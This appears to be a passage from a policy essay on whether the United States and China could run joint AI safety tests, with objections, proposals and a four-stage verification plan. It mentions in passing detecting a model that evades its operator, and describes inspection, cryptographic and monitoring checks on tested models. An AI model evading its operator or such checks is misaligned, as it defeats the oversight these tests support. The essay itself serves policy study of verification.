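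Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties don't trust each other. A sandbox could provide only a little of that verification, since it cannot detect a large training run elsewhere.

Some of the demand for such tools comes from the industry. According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support technology that would help humanity set the pace of automated AI development. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argues that AI control most needs more time and that the two governments could help provide it. But advocates of more time for safety research still have to persuade officials who fear losing the race.

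### Why a government might refuse

Governments might refuse joint testing because they fear losing secrets. An article in Lawfare argues that cryptography and related methods could let the two countries check each other's compliance without revealing those secrets. This is convincing for a test that puts a short list of questions to a model that fits on one chip, since Google and an outside evaluator have already tried something similar. It is less convincing for a test in which a much larger model carries out cyberattacks for a week. The host would then depend mainly on guards, locked rooms and limits on outgoing data, and nobody has shown that these would protect secrets from a rival state.

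A rival could also use safety work as cover for gathering intelligence. McGuire thinks the Chinese government sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. Chinese officials are suspicious too. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude. A delegation can limit what visitors learn by testing public models first and keeping developers' staff out of the room. Sheehan suggests watching what the other side asks for, and would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted looser chip controls in return for promises about safety. This approach would not detect an intelligence officer who asked sensible questions about safety.

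A state could also cooperate with joint tests and cheat elsewhere. McGuire thinks China has a poor record on arms control commitments and little interest in AI safety. Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, objects in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* that this overlooks a range of opinion within China, and points to a September 2026 report linked to China's internet regulator. The report covers dangers ranging from attacks on power grids to a catastrophic loss of control over AI, and calls for testing before deployment. Sacks also acknowledges that protecting the Communist Party is central to Chinese AI regulation. The report is some evidence that Chinese officials take these risks seriously, but a government can fear AI accidents at home and still cheat on an agreement with a rival.

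Joint tests should be designed on the assumption that a participant may cheat. Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in China, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that arms control regimes assumed states might evade them, and that AI verification has to be just as adversarial. Neither government should relax its cyber defences because a rival's model passed. If it did and the rival had cheated, it could be worse off than with no test.

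A government might also refuse joint testing because it could delay releases. Suppose each test held back a model by 30 days, the longest period of government access before early release that the American order of June 2026 allows. That would be about an eighth of the American lead over China, which McGuire puts at eight months. But the developer could keep training its next model during testing, so customers would get each model 30 days late without the delay growing from one model to the next. An inspector might still drag out a dispute to hurt a competitor. To prevent this, the agreement could set a deadline after which the developer may release the model even if it has not passed.

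Unequal benefit is the hardest objection to answer. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent said in May he did not think there would be AI talks if China were leading. The leader has more to lose from a leak. The United States would also gain less from a simple exchange of tests because, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, China's models are almost all open source and American experts can test them at home.

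China could make the exchange fairer by letting American inspectors test a model before its developer publishes the weights, when a bad result could still affect the release. According to Delo, the Chinese government has sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. But MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, so the Americans should ask only for a test and let China decide whether to publish the model. If Chinese developers begin to keep their best models closed, the Americans will have more to gain from an equal exchange.

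### How far the proposals go

Supporters of talks disagree about whether the two governments need some trust before they can verify anything. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and limits on release only after a gradual process had restored a minimum level of trust. Dong thinks this is the wrong order, because Cold War governments did not wait for trust before controlling arms, but relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections. Sheehan considers trust both unrealistic and unnecessary. He thinks dialogue can make each side confident that the other understands the risks, even if neither trusts the other's intentions.

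American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions together in 1988, which helped make ratification of a treaty possible. This supports Dong's sequence, but both governments had signed that treaty long before. Washington and Beijing have no AI treaty to verify, so their technical cooperation would have to begin without that kind of agreed purpose.

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would require the least from the two governments. Each would make its own models safer for its own reasons, share some testing methods and learn what the other is doing. If American experts spent two days with Chinese experts discussing how to detect a model that evades its operator, the Americans could probably tell whether their counterparts had thought hard about the problem. They could not tell whether a developer in Hangzhou used the Chinese experts' methods, and Sheehan acknowledges that understanding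 a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want a regular exchange without bargaining. They would leave out chip controls and Chinese access to American models, and would not aim for a treaty or even shared norms. Such an exchange could survive a trade dispute better than a deal that tied safety to chips. But it cannot extend to a joint test of a secret model, because no government would open its test room to a rival without getting something in return, such as a visit to the rival's test room, and that is a bargain even if neither side mentions chips.

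Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and researchers from several countries to decide together which abilities to test. This appeals to China partly because American institutions currently write most of the standards. Bessent gave that concern some support in May, when he spoke of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and rolling them out to the world. But the third party could repeat a test on a secret model only at the host's site and with both governments' approval. Dong expects disputes over red lines and the origin of test data to continue, and thinks one certificate would not be enough because developers update their models so often.

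Goldstein and Salib go much further and propose a joint laboratory that would build models for both countries. They argue that a model can be copied at almost no cost, so the leading country could share its model and still use it. Leaks between the two countries' researchers would then be an advantage rather than a danger. This removes the main difficulty of a joint sandbox, but it requires the United States to give up its lead. Bessent described that lead in November as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so the proposal has little chance for now.

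McGuire accepts talks but wants them to be narrow and accompanied by "maximum pressure". Under his plan, the United States would close the loopholes in its export controls and lengthen its lead from eight months to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits, and would comply because it expected Washington to catch any violation. Until then, he thinks any agreement would be "impossible to verify".

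These claims are in tension. If American models will one day be able to detect Chinese violations, then verification depends on tools and effort, and Harack and colleagues think several years of serious work could make rules on data centres verifiable. McGuire's claim about verification is also too strong for a joint sandbox, which needs to establish only that a particular model failed a particular test. The claim is much more plausible when applied to verifying that China has no better model elsewhere. His plan could also go on indefinitely. If Qian is right that no American lead ever feels large enough, the United States might keep up the pressure without ever becoming ready to negotiate.

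McGuire's political prediction has proved more accurate. The meetings of 2026 have produced talks and a channel for warnings, but no announced limits on either side's models. VOA reports that after the September summit, McGuire said such results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, although he thought dialogue could still build confidence. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

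Experts from the two countries have nevertheless agreed on some options. On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve authors from the United States, China and Europe published a paper (Shih et al.) that draws lessons from past cooperation and discusses three complementary ways to check claims about AI: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

A joint test could combine oversight through inspectors, auditors and a right to see records, proof from cryptography or a chip's signed report of what it ran, and infrastructure such as monitoring equipment at the data centre. Inspectors can work with today's tools but might miss a hidden change to a program. A cryptographic proof would reveal the change but could not show that the testers chose good tasks. Monitoring equipment could help show whether the model later in use was the one they tested.

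Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as work with governments and industry. Their paper is a sign that Chinese and Western experts can discuss verification in the same terms, but it does not commit their governments to anything.

### A path in four stages

The two governments could begin with the parts of a joint test that expose almost nothing and leave the parts that involve real secrets until last. Each stage should be worth doing even if the next one never happens. Each should also have a deadline, because otherwise a government that only wanted to look cooperative could spend years exchanging documents.

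| Stage | What each side exposes | What it should show before the two sides go further |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Scoring rules, stopping rules and harmless sample tasks | Both teams judge the same records in nearly the same way |
| Testing public models | Some of its skill at getting the most out of a model | Both teams get similar scores or can explain the difference |
| Rehearsing with dummy secrets | Its equipment and some of its methods of attack | The dummy secrets stay inside, and inspectors notice a swapped model |
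| Testing an unreleased model | A real model and real tasks | Both sides sign the result, their logs match, and neither finds a leak |

To exchange methods, the delegations need people who can run a test as well as officials who can approve one, or they may repeat the failure in Geneva. Xiao suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and meetings in third countries where researchers can disagree without fear of trouble at home. Bucknall and colleagues also consider common protocols one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation between rivals. The group could give each side's team the same 200 records of agents attacking a mock network and ask them to decide separately which attacks succeeded. If each team independently misjudged 5% of the records, they would disagree on about 19. Many more disagreements would mean that the teams understood the rules differently and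 should rewrite them before testing anything together.

Bessent's remarks of 10 November cover only this stage. In the next, each team would test the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, in its own country. Suppose a model's true success rate on an attack is 10% and each team makes 300 attempts. In 95% of such comparisons, chance alone would keep the two scores within

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 300) ≈ 0.048

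or about 5 percentage points, of each other. A larger gap should send the engineers looking for a difference in tools, instructions or scoring. They should expect to find some, because even American and British testers got conflicting results when they tested the same OpenAI model. The American centre would also have to share its evaluations with China after reportedly pausing their publication in June.

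For the rehearsal, the host would treat a public model as secret, and the inspectors would treat invented tasks the same way. Each side would hide a long random number in its material, and attackers would try to extract the numbers. A government team that succeeded might not report it, so the two sides should also pay outside attackers for every number they recover. Even if thirty attempts failed, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, and the attempts would not cover methods that the attackers withheld.

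The host could also toss a coin before each of ten sessions and, on heads, secretly replace the model with a slightly retrained copy. After each session, the inspectors would say whether they had seen the original. If they were only guessing, they would get all ten right once in 1,024 tries. On a day that neither delegation knew beforehand, a technician could send a harmless signal across the boundary to test whether both meters caught it, whether either side could stop the run, and how quickly a warning reached the other capital. To send that warning through the incident channel, the two governments would first have to define an incident.

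Success in these stages would show that the equipment and the people could do the job, but not that either government was honest, since a state that wanted to steal a model would follow the rules until a real one was present. When the first unreleased model is tested, the limits on what can leave should therefore be as strict as they would be for a delegation with a bad record.

Neither side should offer its best model for testing. An American developer could offer an older, unreleased model, and a Chinese developer could offer one whose weights it planned to publish a month later, so that either would lose much less if its model were stolen. The delegations could test both models in the same week, each at a site run by its host, so that neither government had to go first and hope for a return visit. They could start by testing a single claim about cyberattacks and release only the score.

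Even if both sides sign the two results, they should wait some months before testing a newer model, because a leak might take time to discover. During that time they would also learn whether the results had mattered to anyone. Before the first test, each government should write down, at least privately, what it would do if the rival's model passed and if it failed. A government that would do the same thing in both cases has little reason to risk its own model to learn the result.
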